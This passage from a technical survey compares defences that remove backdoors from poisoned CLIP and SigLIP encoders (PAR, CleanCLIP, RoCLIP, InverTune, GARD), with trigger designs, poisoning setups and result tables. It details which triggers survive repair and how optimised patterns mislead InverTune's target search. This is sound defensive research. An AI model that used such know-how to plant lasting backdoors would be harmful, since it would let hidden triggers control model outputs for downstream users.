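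## PAR, which pushes the encoders away from their poisoned state

CleanCLIP weakens a trigger by training the encoder to match each image with a distorted copy of itself. Singh and colleagues showed that how well this works depends on what the trigger looks like, since a few plain patterns survive the repair. Their alternative, PAR (Perturb and Recover), replaces this self-supervised loss with one that pushes the embeddings of clean images and captions far from those the poisoned model gave them, while the ordinary contrastive loss keeps matching pairs together. They released the work in 2024, and it appeared in the Findings of CVPR 2026.

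### Structured triggers

The standard BadNet and Blended triggers consist of random noise. Singh and colleagues replaced the noise with simple patterns:

- BadNet-Stripes: a small patch of coloured stripes.
- Blended-Stripes: faint stripes across the whole picture.
- Blended-Triangles: low-contrast triangles across the whole picture.
- Blended-Text: the word "Watermarked" printed over the picture, much like the mark on a stock photograph.

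"Perturb and Recover" planted each trigger in OpenAI's CLIP by fine-tuning it on 400,000 CC3M pairs, 2,000 of them poisoned, and then ran CleanCLIP with 250,000 other pairs. On the ResNet-50 CLIP, CleanCLIP cut the attack success rate from 99.2% to 14.5% for a noise patch, but only from 99.8% to 62.3% for the striped patch.

Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to AutoAugment, the set of strong distortions CleanCLIP uses to alter its images. They suppose that some of these distortions resemble random noise, so the encoder also learns to ignore noise triggers. Stripes and letters are still there after the distortion. To test this, they added stripes to the distortions. The ASR of Blended-Stripes after repair fell from 61.8% to 0.1%, while that of Blended-Text fell only from 42.4% to 34.6%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't add every possible pattern to the distortions.

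Giving the self-supervised loss more weight did not help either. When Singh and colleagues raised its weight as high as 1,000 for the striped patch, accuracy fell while ASR stayed roughly constant. Tripling the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00003 did work, cutting ASR from 89.1% to 16.8%, though accuracy also fell from 55.5% to 49.8%. They conclude that CleanCLIP removes backdoors by moving the weights away from the poisoned model, not through its self-supervised loss.

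That is too strong as a general claim. On the encoders that Bansal and colleagues trained from scratch, the ordinary loss alone left the BadNet backdoor almost intact, and adding the self-supervised loss removed most of it. The explanation based on noise has exceptions too, although structured triggers are usually harder for CleanCLIP. On ViT-B/32, a version of CLIP with a vision transformer as its image encoder, CleanCLIP reduced the ASR of Blended-Stripes from 99.8% to 15.2%, even though its distortions included no stripes. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *InverTune* that CleanCLIP left an ASR of 52.36% for an ordinary Blended trigger, which is made of noise.

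### PAR's loss and its threshold

PAR keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model for comparison. For each batch of N clean pairs, it measures how far the image embeddings have moved from those of the frozen copy:

$$
S_I=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert I_j-I_j^{P}\rVert^2 = 2-\frac{2}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos(I_j,I_j^{P})
$$

The superscript P marks the frozen copy's embedding. The second form follows because all embeddings have length one. S_T is the same quantity for captions. PAR then minimises

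$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}}=\mathcal{L}-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathbb{1}[S_I\le\tau]\,S_I+\mathbb{1}[S_T\le\tau]\,S_T\right)
$$

where L is the ordinary contrastive loss and the symbol 𝟙 equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. While the average distance is below the threshold τ, increasing it lowers the loss, so training pushes the encoder away from its poisoned state. Above τ the distance term disappears, and only the contrastive loss remains. If a later batch falls back below the threshold, the push resumes.

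Singh and colleagues set τ to 2.15. Solving 2 − 2cos = 2.15 gives an average cosine similarity of −0.075 between an image's embeddings before and after PAR, or an angle of about 94 degrees. The embeddings of two unrelated photographs are usually more similar than this.

PAR changes the embeddings, so an image-search company that has stored millions of them must compute them all again, and a classifier trained on the old ones will no longer work. Singh and colleagues object to repairs that add parameters because those repairs change the embeddings, but the same objection applies to their own method.

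### The loss can be low with the backdoor intact

The case for PAR assumes that moving the embeddings far enough destroys the link between trigger and label. The formula does not guarantee this. Suppose training turned all image and text embeddings together by the same rotation R. A rotation preserves angles, so for every image and every caption

$$
\langle RI,RT\rangle=\langle I,T\rangle
$$

The simplest case reverses the sign of every number in every embedding. S_I and S_T would then both equal 4, which is their maximum and well past the threshold. The contrastive loss and every zero-shot label would stay the same. A dog image with the trigger would still match the banana caption as closely as it did in the poisoned model. Each CLIP encoder ends in a linear layer, so reversing the signs of that layer's weights would be enough to produce this change.

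This argument comes from the formula, not from an experiment, and it means that the case for PAR depends on what training does in practice. The training curves suggest that training does more than rotate the embeddings, because the contrastive loss rises sharply at the start of the repair and a shared rotation would leave it unchanged. The two encoders therefore seem to lose much of their alignment with each other and then rebuild it from clean pairs. ASR falls during the first phase and continues to fall after the distance reaches the threshold. A plausible reason, as with CleanCLIP, is that nothing in the clean pairs supports the link to the trigger.

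### Results on two encoders

The tables give clean accuracy on ImageNet, then ASR, in percent. The first is for ResNet-50.

| Trigger | Poisoned | RoCLIP | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, noise | 57.5 / 99.2 | 47.4 / 75.1 | 53.0 / 14.5 | 53.3 / 6.3 |
| BadNet-Stripes | 57.6 / 99.8 | 48.2 / 82.0 | 53.0 / 62.3 | 53.0 / 42.4 |
| Blended, noise | 57.7 / 99.4 | 47.9 / 1.5 | 53.4 / 19.5 | 53.6 / 0.0 |
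| Blended-Stripes | 57.6 / 95.6 | 47.9 / 7.0 | 53.1 / 61.8 | 53.5 / 0.1 |
| Blended-Triangles | 57.4 / 85.7 | 47.2 / 37.1 | 52.9 / 48.7 | 52.9 / 10.3 |
| Blended-Text | 56.9 / 95.6 | 47.2 / 59.1 | 53.3 / 42.4 | 53.4 / 18.1 |
| WaNet | 57.7 / 99.2 | 47.2 / 2.0 | 52.9 / 0.0 | 54.4 / 0.0 |

The second is for ViT-B/32, with the same threshold.

| Trigger | Poisoned | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
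| BadNet, noise | 59.6 / 89.9 | 55.1 / 6.4 | 55.5 / 0.1 |
| BadNet-Stripes | 59.8 / 99.1 | 54.7 / 86.8 | 54.4 / 50.1 |
| Blended, noise | 58.6 / 50.9 | 55.0 / 0.1 | 55.5 / 0.0 |
| Blended-Stripes | 59.7 / 99.8 | 55.0 / 15.2 | 54.6 / 0.1 |
| Blended-Triangles | 58.9 / 99.7 | 54.6 / 91.4 | 54.9 / 15.9 |
| Blended-Text | 59.3 / 99.8 | 54.7 / 62.9 | 56.1 / 37.3 |

PAR did at least as well as CleanCLIP against every trigger, with about the same accuracy. It almost eliminated the noise and Blended-Stripes backdoors. It failed mainly on the striped patch, which still had an ASR of 42.4% on ResNet-50 and 50.1% on ViT-B/32. The watermark text also still worked on more than a third of images with ViT-B/32.

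PAR's advantage over CleanCLIP for the striped patch depends on the target label. With "strawberry" as the target, the ASR was 72.9% after CleanCLIP and 28.8% after PAR. With "refrigerator", it was 37.7% and 34.4%. That 3.3-point gap is smaller than the standard deviation of 6.1 points across PAR runs with the same trigger and "banana" as the target. PAR also did better at lower poisoning rates. When 0.25% of the pairs were poisoned, half the usual share, the ASR was 19% after PAR and 40% after CleanCLIP.

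Singh and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by tuning each method on the ResNet-50 encoder with the striped patch, and by choosing τ so that PAR matched CleanCLIP's accuracy there. With either method, each pass through the data takes about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary CLIP training, but PAR ran for ten passes and CleanCLIP for five. With ten passes, CleanCLIP reduced the ASR of the striped patch to 33.0%, below PAR's, though its accuracy fell to 49.7%.

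Sun and colleagues tested PAR separately on ResNet-50, with "mushroom" as the target. PAR left an ASR of 6.03% for BadNet and 0.16% for Blended, very close to the original results. It did less well against SIG, a wave pattern across the whole image, leaving an ASR of 22.94%, compared with 9.89% for CleanerCLIP. Against BadCLIP, PAR's results varied widely with the encoder.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also list results for PAR, but these should not count as another independent test. They wrongly describe PAR as a method that adapts prompts. Their figures for a "physical" trigger on a ViT-B/16 encoder, 53.0% accuracy and 42.4% ASR, exactly match those that Singh and colleagues published for the striped patch on ResNet-50.

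### RoCLIP adapted for fine-tuning

RoCLIP trains an encoder from scratch on data that may be poisoned. At regular intervals, it replaces an image's caption with the most similar caption from a changing pool. A triggered picture of a dog may then get a caption about dogs instead of the attacker's caption about bananas. RoCLIP distorts images with AutoAugment.

Singh and colleagues adapted RoCLIP by starting from OpenAI's CLIP and training for 24 passes on the 400,000 pairs that included the poison. The RoCLIP column therefore appears to show how well the method prevents a backdoor from forming during fine-tuning. CleanCLIP and PAR had to remove an existing backdoor but received clean data, so the comparison is only a rough guide. RoCLIP stopped most of the backdoor for Blended-Stripes and WaNet, as it did for the Blended noise trigger, and again lost about ten points of accuracy. A higher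 learning rate lowered the ASR of the striped patch from 82.0% to 45.0%, but also reduced accuracy from 48.2% to 40.7%.

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, tested RoCLIP as a repair for encoders that already had a backdoor, using 100,000 clean pairs. On ViT-B/32, RoCLIP left a BadNet ASR of 47.91%, whereas fine-tuning with the ordinary loss alone left 13.72% at slightly higher accuracy. On the larger ViT-L/14, RoCLIP left 97.56%. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that retraining a poisoned encoder with RoCLIP reduced ASR from 78% to zero, but also reduced accuracy by almost a third, from 9.60% to 6.63%.

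SafeCLIP, a successor to RoCLIP that sorts the training data into safe and suspicious pairs, was even harder to adapt. With it, Singh and colleagues obtained only 39% accuracy and an ASR of 41% on Blended-Stripes. They also tested PAR on an encoder poisoned from scratch, which they trained on a million CC3M pairs with a Blended trigger. PAR cut its ASR from 91.3% to zero, but the encoder was very weak, with an accuracy of about 6%.

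### Retrieval reveals damage that zero-shot labels miss

Singh and colleagues also used the encoders to find captions for 5,000 pictures from MSCOCO. The attack succeeds if the target appears in any of the five captions that best match a triggered picture. On ResNet-50, PAR reduced the ASR of every structured trigger to 24.1% or less, while CleanCLIP left it between 32.5% and 76.0%.

On ViT-B/32, PAR did little to stop the triangles in retrieval. The retrieval ASR was 99.9% before any repair, 91.5% after PAR and 98.5% after CleanCLIP. Yet the same encoder had an ImageNet ASR of only 15.9%. The target must be the best match to change a zero-shot label, but for retrieval it only needs to be among the first five. An embedding that has moved part of the way back from the target can therefore avoid the target label and still have the target among its first five matches. Raising the threshold to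 2.3 reduced the retrieval ASR only to about 89%.

A related measurement shows how much of the original content the encoder recovers. With the triangles on ViT-B/32, the best match after PAR was one of the picture's own captions for 43.4% of clean pictures but only 2.1% of triggered ones. So most triggered pictures that are no longer labelled "banana" have not returned to their correct position. Even for Blended-Stripes on ResNet-50, where the ImageNet ASR was 0.1%, the figures were 44.0% for clean pictures and 27.9% for triggered ones. The stripes may cause some of this gap by obscuring the picture, but it is hard to know how much without the same measurement on an encoder that was never poisoned. CleanCLIP did worse on these triggered pictures, at 8.6%.

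### The schedule, distortions and data behind the results

PAR differs from CleanCLIP in its learning-rate schedule as well as its loss. It starts at a high learning rate and lowers it in two stages, which helps the encoders move away from the poisoned model quickly. When Singh and colleagues used CleanCLIP's schedule instead, PAR left an ASR of 51.5% for the striped patch and 25.4% for Blended-Stripes. Both are below CleanCLIP's results, so the loss helps. With its own schedule, PAR reduced the ASR for Blended-Stripes to 0.1%, though accuracy was 1.6 points lower. The schedule therefore accounts for a good part of PAR's success.

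PAR also distorts its training images, though less than CleanCLIP does. It adds random noise to about half of them, and blanks out a small patch in about half. Against Blended-Stripes on ResNet-50, the choice made a clear difference:

| Distortion | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Blank patch only | 52.4% | 18.7% |
| Random noise only | 50.9% | 0.2% |
| Both | 53.5% | 0.1% |

These results complicate the claim that PAR has no bias towards particular triggers. Noise helped a great deal even against stripes, and the blank patches cover 0.5% to 1% of the image, about the same area as a BadNet patch. A run without distortions would show how much the distance term achieves by itself, but Singh and colleagues do not report one.

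The amount of clean data matters too, and a defender with little of it loses accuracy even when the repair succeeds. With 50,000 pairs instead of 250,000, the ASR of the striped patch after repair rose from 42.4% to 76.8% and accuracy fell from 53.0% to 48.4%. Blended-Stripes was easier to remove, and 100,000 pairs brought its ASR down to 0.5%, but accuracy was again only about 48%.

PAR tolerates some poison in the repair data. With 50 poisoned pairs among the 250,000, it reduced the ASR of Blended-Stripes to 10.7%, with an accuracy of 50.8%. That ASR is a hundred times the ASR after repair with clean data, but much lower than without repair.

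PAR also lowers accuracy when an encoder has no backdoor to remove. When Singh and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's original ResNet-50 encoder, ImageNet accuracy dropped from 59.6% to 54.3%. An owner who repairs every downloaded encoder as a precaution would lose about five points on each clean one.

### Repair with synthetic pairs

Collecting 250,000 trustworthy image-caption pairs can be hard because someone has to check them or write the captions. Singh and colleagues tried replacing them with pairs from SynthCLIP, a dataset with images generated by a text-to-image model. The table shows results for ViT-B/32, with clean performance followed by ASR.

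| Trigger and repair data | ImageNet | COCO retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet-Stripes, 250,000 real pairs | 54.4 / 50.1 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
| BadNet-Stripes, 250,000 synthetic | 50.0 / 15.9 | 71.0 / 22.6 |
| BadNet-Stripes, 500,000 synthetic | 48.0 / 3.7 | 69.4 / 8.8 |
| Blended-Text, 250,000 real pairs | 56.1 / 37.3 | 70.2 / 45.4 |
| Blended-Text, 250,000 synthetic | 49.5 / 5.9 | 70.2 / 15.1 |
| Blended-Text, 500,000 synthetic | 49.3 / 5.2 | 70.2 / 11.0 |

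The synthetic pairs removed far more of both backdoors than real pairs did, but left ImageNet accuracy 4.4 to 6.8 points lower. For the striped patch, repair with 500,000 synthetic pairs reduced accuracy by a fifth from the poisoned encoder's 59.8%. Retrieval did not decline in the same way, perhaps because SynthCLIP's captions describe their pictures better than web captions do. Synthetic data is therefore a better choice for image search than for classifying images into a thousand categories.

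When Singh and colleagues varied the threshold on ResNet-50, real and synthetic pairs gave similar trade-offs between accuracy and ASR, with slightly lower accuracy for the synthetic ones. Real pairs could also remove the striped patch completely with a larger loss of accuracy, so synthetic pictures are not necessarily better at removing backdoors. Raising the threshold with real pairs helped less on ViT-B/32, where a threshold of 2.3 lowered the ASR of the striped patch from 50.1% to 40.6% and accuracy from 54.4% to 52.3%.

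### A larger encoder and SigLIP

Singh and colleagues repeated the test on ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP encoder, and on a SigLIP model. Each cell gives ImageNet accuracy, then ASR.

| Encoder and trigger | Poisoned | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, BadNet-Stripes | 73.5 / 100.0 | 68.7 / 84.5 | 65.8 / 0.0 |
| ViT-L/14, Blended-Text | 73.7 / 99.3 | 68.9 / 83.4 | 65.2 / 17.0 |
| SigLIP, BadNet-Stripes | 74.8 / 99.8 | 70.2 / 56.8 | 70.1 / 36.6 |
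| SigLIP, Blended-Text | 74.7 / 99.4 | 68.4 / 87.6 | 69.3 / 30.9 |

On ViT-L/14, PAR eliminated the striped-patch backdoor, which it had failed to eliminate on both smaller encoders. It also reduced accuracy by about eight points, compared with five for CleanCLIP, so part of the gain may come from a more drastic repair. The patch and poisoning procedure differed from those used on the smaller encoders, with larger images and twice the share of poisoned pairs.

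SigLIP needed a different threshold because its loss is on a different scale. Singh and colleagues chose 3.4, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of −0.7, or an angle of 134 degrees, but they did not search for the best value. PAR again left less of the backdoor than CleanCLIP on ImageNet, but its retrieval results were poor. For the striped patch, clean retrieval fell from 85.0% to 74.4% with PAR and to 80.4% with CleanCLIP, and the two methods left almost the same retrieval ASR, 60.1% and 61.8%. A better threshold might improve PAR's retrieval results, although a defender could not use ASR to find it.

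### The re-poisoning test

Singh and colleagues also tried an attack aimed at PAR. They took an encoder that PAR had repaired, poisoned it again, and ran PAR a second time. The original poisoned encoder was far from the newly poisoned one and still matched clean images with their captions, so PAR could have returned to it and restored the old backdoor.

| Stage, Blended-Stripes | Clean accuracy | ASR |
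|---|---|---|
| First poisoning | 58.6% | 98.6% |
| First repair | 53.5% | 0.1% |
| Second poisoning | 53.7% | 98.0% |
| Second repair | 48.2% | 0.1% |

PAR did not return to the old backdoor. This is useful evidence that training avoids at least one solution the loss permits, but it is a weak test of an adaptive attack. The test used only Blended-Stripes, which PAR removes almost perfectly, and not the striped patch, which survives the first repair without any adaptation. The second poisoning also followed the ordinary procedure, whereas a stronger attacker would control the training of the published checkpoint and look for a backdoor that persists when the clean embeddings move. The two repairs together lowered accuracy by more than ten points, so an owner can't keep repairing an encoder each time new poison gets in.

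## InverTune, RVPT and CBPT, which repair with little clean data

CleanCLIP and PAR fine-tune the whole model, usually on 100,000 to 500,000 trusted pairs. Three later methods change much less of the model and need less clean data. Sun and colleagues' InverTune reconstructs a working substitute for the trigger and adjusts only the neurons that respond to it. Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning (RVPT) freezes CLIP's weights and adds a small set of learned vectors to the image encoder. Class-wise Backdoor Prompt Tuning (CBPT) also freezes the weights and changes only the text that represents each class. InverTune aims to repair the encoder for every use, while RVPT and CBPT tune it for a particular classification task.

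### Adversarial perturbations as a clue to the backdoor

A defender who had the trigger could train the encoder to treat each image the same with and without it. Without the trigger, the defender needs a substitute. Adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image computed to make a model misclassify it, can help find one. Clean encoders are also vulnerable to these perturbations, but in a poisoned encoder the backdoor makes a wrong label easy to produce, so a search for perturbations tends to find the backdoor.

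Kuang, Liang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Adversarial Backdoor Defense in CLIP* that adversarial images and triggered images have similar features inside a poisoned CLIP model. Their defence uses adversarial images as the altered copies during fine-tuning, because ordinary distortions don't capture the distinctive features of triggered images. Singh and colleagues later found the same weakness in CleanCLIP, whose distortions did little against triggers made of stripes or letters.

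Sun and colleagues found that adversarial and triggered images both matched the target label's caption, but their image embeddings formed separate clusters. An adversarial perturbation can therefore reveal the target label without being a good copy of the trigger, so InverTune finds the label and reconstructs the trigger in separate steps.

### Step one: finding the target label

InverTune first computes a universal perturbation, a single change r that it can add to any image. It looks for the r that maximises

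$$
\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{k\neq y}\cos(I(x+r),T_k)-\cos(I(x+r),T_y)\right],\qquad \lVert r\rVert\le\delta
$$

Here y is the correct class of image x, T_y is the embedding of that class's caption, and T_k is the embedding of another class's caption. The limit δ keeps the change small. Any wrong label counts as a success in the search, so the defender doesn't have to guess the attacker's target.

The defender then classifies a set of images with and without r and picks the label whose frequency rises most:

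$$
y_t=\arg\max_y\left(P_{\text{adv}}(y)-P_{\text{clean}}(y)\right)
$$

The wrong labels should vary from run to run in a clean model but concentrate on the target in a poisoned one. Sun and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50 versions of OpenAI's CLIP, using 50,000 ImageNet images and "mushroom" as the target. The table shows the rise in each label's frequency, in percentage points. BadEncoder, an attack by Jia and colleagues, alters only the image encoder.

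| Attack | Rise for "mushroom" | Next largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 39.93 | 23.28 (echidna) |
| Blended | 61.06 | 4.76 (doormat) |
| SIG | 37.40 | 17.59 (agaric) |
| WaNet | 26.38 | 25.99 (agaric) |
| BadEncoder | 4.20 | 0.58 (pillow) |

The method found the correct label every time, but sometimes by a small margin. For WaNet, fewer than 200 images separated "mushroom" from "agaric", which is a kind of mushroom.

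Sun and colleagues also offer a proof that the universal perturbation is "functionally equivalent" to the trigger. The proof assumes that the trigger shifts every image embedding in roughly the same direction, and that this direction is the most efficient way to raise similarity with any wrong caption. The conclusion follows almost directly from these assumptions, so the proof adds little to the measurements. One of their experiments, described below, contradicts a strict reading of the claim.

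### Step two: reconstructing the trigger

Once it has a label, InverTune searches for a trigger that produces it. This is trigger inversion. The candidate has two parts, a pattern t and a mask m that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

$$
\tilde x=m\odot t+(1-m)\odot x
$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. InverTune adjusts m and t to minimise a weighted sum of four losses:

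$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}=5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{emb}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}+0.01\,\lVert m\rVert_1
$$

The first loss falls as the altered image matches the target label's caption more closely than it matches the other captions. The second is the distance between the image's embeddings before and after the change, and the third measures how different the two images look. The last term penalises large masks. Minimising these terms together favours a slight change to the image that still produces the target label.

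The reconstructed triggers were nearly as effective as the originals. The original BadNet trigger had an ASR of 87.73% and its reconstruction had 83.73%, and the gap was four to six points for all five attacks in the table. For BadNet and BadEncoder, the reconstruction appeared in the correct corner of the image. For the pervasive triggers, it was an irregular pattern that looked unlike the original but had a similar effect.

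This step is more sensitive to its settings than the final results suggest. Raising the weight on the mask from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the ASR of the reconstructed Blended trigger from 90.21% to 20.02%, and that of the SIG trigger from 76.38% to 12.44%. Penalizing large masks suits a patch trigger but makes it harder to reconstruct a trigger that covers the whole image. A defender can at least detect this failure without the real trigger, by adding the reconstructed one to clean images and counting how many receive the suspected label.

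### Step three: tuning the neurons that respond

InverTune next compares the activations, or internal signals, that clean images and their altered copies produce. For each layer it computes

$$
d=\frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{triggered}}\rVert}{\lVert\mu_{\text{clean}}\rVert}
$$

where each μ is an average over the images. It selects layers whose d exceeds the mean across layers by more than one standard deviation. Within those layers, a clustering algorithm divides the neurons into two groups according to how strongly they respond to the trigger, and InverTune tunes only the more responsive group.

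The selected layers depend on the architecture. In ResNet-50, the last of four stages had a d of 1.38, while the other three were below 0.18. In ViT-B/32, the fourth and fifth of twelve blocks stood out, but by a much smaller margin. Retraining only the last layers would therefore miss the most affected part of the transformer.

The tuning loss has two terms:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{tune}}=\sum_{i}\left(a_i(x)-a_i(\tilde x)\right)^2+\beta\left(\cos(I(x),T)-\cos(I^{P}(x),T)\right)^2
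$$

The sum runs over the selected neurons, a_i is a neuron's activation, and I^P is the embedding from a frozen copy of the poisoned encoder. The first term makes the neurons respond to an altered image as they do to the clean one. The second keeps the similarity between clean images and captions close to its original value. Without the second term (β = 0), accuracy fell to 0.12%, close to guessing among 1,000 classes. An encoder could satisfy the first term alone by giving every image the same activations. Sun and colleagues set β to 0.5.

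Tuning takes 200 steps on a single batch of 64 clean images. The steps before tuning use 50,000 ImageNet images, a tenth of the 500,000 clean CC3M pairs the other methods received. These images also don't have to come from the dataset the attacker poisoned.

To test whether reconstruction is necessary, Sun and colleagues ran the last step with the universal perturbation in place of the reconstructed trigger. The repaired encoders still had an ASR of 23.24% for BadNet and 89.92% for Blended, compared with 0.02% and 0.14% for the full method. This gap suggests that the perturbation is not equivalent to the trigger.

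### InverTune's results on labels and retrieval

The table shows clean accuracy, then ASR, in percent. For COCO retrieval, accuracy is the share of pictures with one of their own captions among the ten best matches, and the attack succeeds if a caption about mushrooms is among those ten.

| Attack | ImageNet, no repair | ImageNet, InverTune | COCO, no repair | COCO, InverTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
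| BadNet | 58.21 / 87.73 | 56.12 / 0.02 | 69.94 / 95.88 | 71.12 / 0.04 |
| Blended | 58.74 / 96.35 | 53.50 / 0.14 | 71.20 / 99.76 | 69.16 / 0.52 |
| SIG | 58.30 / 82.57 | 54.27 / 0.28 | 70.28 / 97.42 | 69.94 / 1.12 |
| WaNet | 58.64 / 96.18 | 54.76 / 0.09 | 71.16 / 99.60 | 68.98 / 0.48 |
| BadEncoder | 53.10 / 80.13 | 55.84 / 1.02 | 72.07 / 98.13 | 68.02 / 1.73 |

The retrieval figures are more impressive. PAR showed that an image can stop being classified as the target and still have the target among its closest captions. In this test, PAR left a retrieval ASR of 15.43% for BadNet and 31.09% for SIG, whereas InverTune left 0.04% and 1.12%. Sun and colleagues changed PAR's learning rates because the original ones worked poorly on their larger dataset, so the comparison may not show PAR at its best. InverTune's result is still good evidence that its repair changes the encoder's general behaviour,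 since the repair used ImageNet photographs and the test used natural captions.

InverTune also did little harm to an encoder without a backdoor, lowering its accuracy from 59.69% to about 59%. PAR lowered a clean encoder's accuracy by about five points. An owner could therefore use InverTune as a precaution. On the clean encoder, the first step gave a different label in each run ("wool" in one, "desktop computer" in another), and the reconstructed triggers worked on less than 0.2% of images. A failed reconstruction is therefore a sign that the encoder may be clean.

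Several backdoors in one encoder are harder to remove than one. Sun and colleagues planted four with BadCLIP, an attack designed for CLIP, and after one round of InverTune three still had attack success rates between 20% and 24%. A second round brought all four below 2.5%, with accuracy at 54.81%. A defender would not know how many rounds to run, but could repeat InverTune's first step after each round and stop when no label stands out as a likely target.

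The InverTune paper also tests two adaptive attacks based on BadCLIP, in which the attacker knows InverTune's losses and settings. One trains the backdoor to work well and to resist reconstruction, and the other trains only for resistance. Against the second, the reconstructed trigger's ASR was only 63.51%, but tuning with it still reduced the real trigger's ASR to 0.01%. For the first attack, tuning reduced the real trigger's ASR to 0.13%. However, both attacks focused on the reconstruction, and InverTune found the right label each time. An attack that misleads InverTune's first step, finding the label, would be a harder test.

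### When InverTune picks the wrong label

Sun and colleagues tested how misidentifying the target affects InverTune by giving it wrong labels for an encoder whose target was "mushroom". With "agaric", a close relative of the target, the ASR after repair was 0.97%, almost as good as with the right label. Unrelated labels left much of the backdoor in place. The ASR was 49.38% with "maillot", the label ranked third in the first step, and 78.88% with "bee", chosen at random.

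InverTune can only identify the attacker's target from a fixed list, in these experiments the 1,000 ImageNet classes, whereas an attacker can choose any phrase. Sun and colleagues argue that the list contains most real-world targets or something similar to them. That is plausible for animals and household objects, but less so for a company's name or a political slogan, which have no obvious close match among the ImageNet classes.

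A later experiment showed that InverTune can choose the wrong label even when the right one is on the list. *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) replaced the optimised patch in a version of BadCLIP with an optimised pattern across the whole picture. The target was "banana", which InverTune had identified correctly with the patch. With the pattern it chose "screen", and the repair lowered the ASR only from 93.77% to 72.62%. When the correct label was supplied and nothing else changed, the ASR after repair was 3.45%. Accuracy was 54.59% after both repairs, so checking accuracy alone would not have shown which one had failed.

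InverTune made a similar error against BadVision, an attack that optimises a faint pattern over the whole picture. It chose "maraca" instead of "mushroom" and left an ASR of 55.70%. The evidence for "maraca" was weak, as it rose by only 8.6 percentage points and "drake" rose by 6.5. But "screen" had accounted for 72.95% of all labels in the other experiment, so even a strong signal can point to the wrong label.

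Wang and colleagues attribute both failures to the first step, which they ran with a small adversarial patch. Such a patch tends to expose backdoors with patch triggers but can miss those with triggers spread across the image. To measure this, they searched for changes that move an image's embedding in BadVision's encoder as far as possible, without using the target. Perturbing the whole image raised the probability of "mushroom" by 30.61 points over a random starting point, while a patch raised it by 0.03 points.

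InverTune identified "mushroom" for Blended, SIG and WaNet in the original tests, so not every pervasive trigger defeats the patch. The two failures involved patterns that an attacker had optimised against the encoder. A defender could run the first step twice, once with a patch and once with a perturbation of the whole image, and compare the labels. Wang and colleagues instead removed the need for a label.

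### GARD repairs without a target label

GARD (Gradient-Guided Adversarial Representation Defense) applies both kinds of change to each clean image during fine-tuning. One alters every pixel by at most 8/255 of the full brightness range. The other replaces a square of 32 × 32 pixels in the centre. GARD computes each change in six steps to move the image's embedding as far as possible from its starting point, then trains the encoder to bring the embedding back:

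$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{GARD}}=\mathcal{L}+0.8\left[1-\cos(I(x^{g}),I(x))\right]+0.8\left[1-\cos(I(x^{p}),I(x))\right]
$$

The superscript g marks the image with the global change, and p marks the one with the patch. Training treats the clean embedding I(x) as fixed, so each update moves the altered images' embeddings towards it. The ordinary contrastive loss, L, keeps images aligned with text. GARD repeats the search throughout training, so as the encoder becomes less sensitive to one change, the next search can find another.

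Wang and colleagues used 20,000 labelled ImageNet photographs, 20 from each class, and paired each photograph with a caption of the form "a photo of a dog". The table shows their results for ViT-B/32, again with accuracy first and ASR second.

| Attack | No repair | PAR | InverTune | GARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 60.03 / 99.92 | 54.66 / 41.16 | 57.29 / 6.10 | 59.36 / 0.10 |
| Blended | 60.18 / 99.86 | 51.59 / 0.08 | 58.33 / 1.98 | 59.23 / 0.01 |
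| SIG | 60.08 / 99.55 | 54.77 / 43.16 | 58.57 / 9.91 | 57.61 / 0.88 |
| BadEncoder | 62.94 / 99.38 | 51.63 / 0.07 | 58.61 / 0.49 | 61.66 / 0.05 |
| BadVision | 61.30 / 99.56 | 51.94 / 11.81 | 57.15 / 55.70 | 60.39 / 0.63 |

InverTune did worse in the rerun than in its original tests. The gap also appeared on ResNet-50, where BadNet's ASR after repair was 5.61% rather than 0.02%, and accuracy was 51.27% rather than 56.12%. One study used a plain yellow patch and the other used random noise, which may explain part of the gap. InverTune still removed most of the effect of every backdoor except BadVision, so the rerun supports the method for the older triggers but not the claim that it nearly always brings ASR below 1%.

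The accuracy test favours GARD, because GARD trains on ImageNet labels and the test uses the same 1,000 classes. On the BadVision encoder, fine-tuning on these 20,000 photographs with the contrastive loss alone raised accuracy from 61.30% to 63.39%, so GARD's adversarial part lowered accuracy by about three points, although the table shows a net drop of only about one. ResNet-50 lost more accuracy, falling from 58.94% to 53.35% after GARD repaired the encoder backdoored with BadNet.

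GARD needs each kind of change to defend against the trigger it resembles. Without the global change, it left an ASR of 36.63% for BadVision, while leaving out the patch made little difference. The reverse was true for BadCLIP, whose trigger is a patch. Ordinary adversarial training, which uses only the global change and pushes images away from their captions, left an ASR of 54.03% for BadNet on ResNet-50.

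#### The same 20,000 images for every method

In the main comparison, each method used its usual data, which was 500,000 pairs for PAR and CleanCLIP. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on ViT-B/32, using the same 20,000 ImageNet photographs for every method. The table gives ASR after repair, in percent.

| Attack | Ordinary loss only | CleanCLIP | PAR | InverTune | GARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
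| BadNet | 99.73 | 99.79 | 97.95 | 7.91 | 0.10 |
| Blended | 90.11 | 33.40 | 0.11 | 2.59 | 0.01 |
| SIG | 93.22 | 90.95 | 80.07 | 9.63 | 0.88 |
| BadVision | 82.89 | 80.79 | 77.71 | 52.16 | 0.63 |

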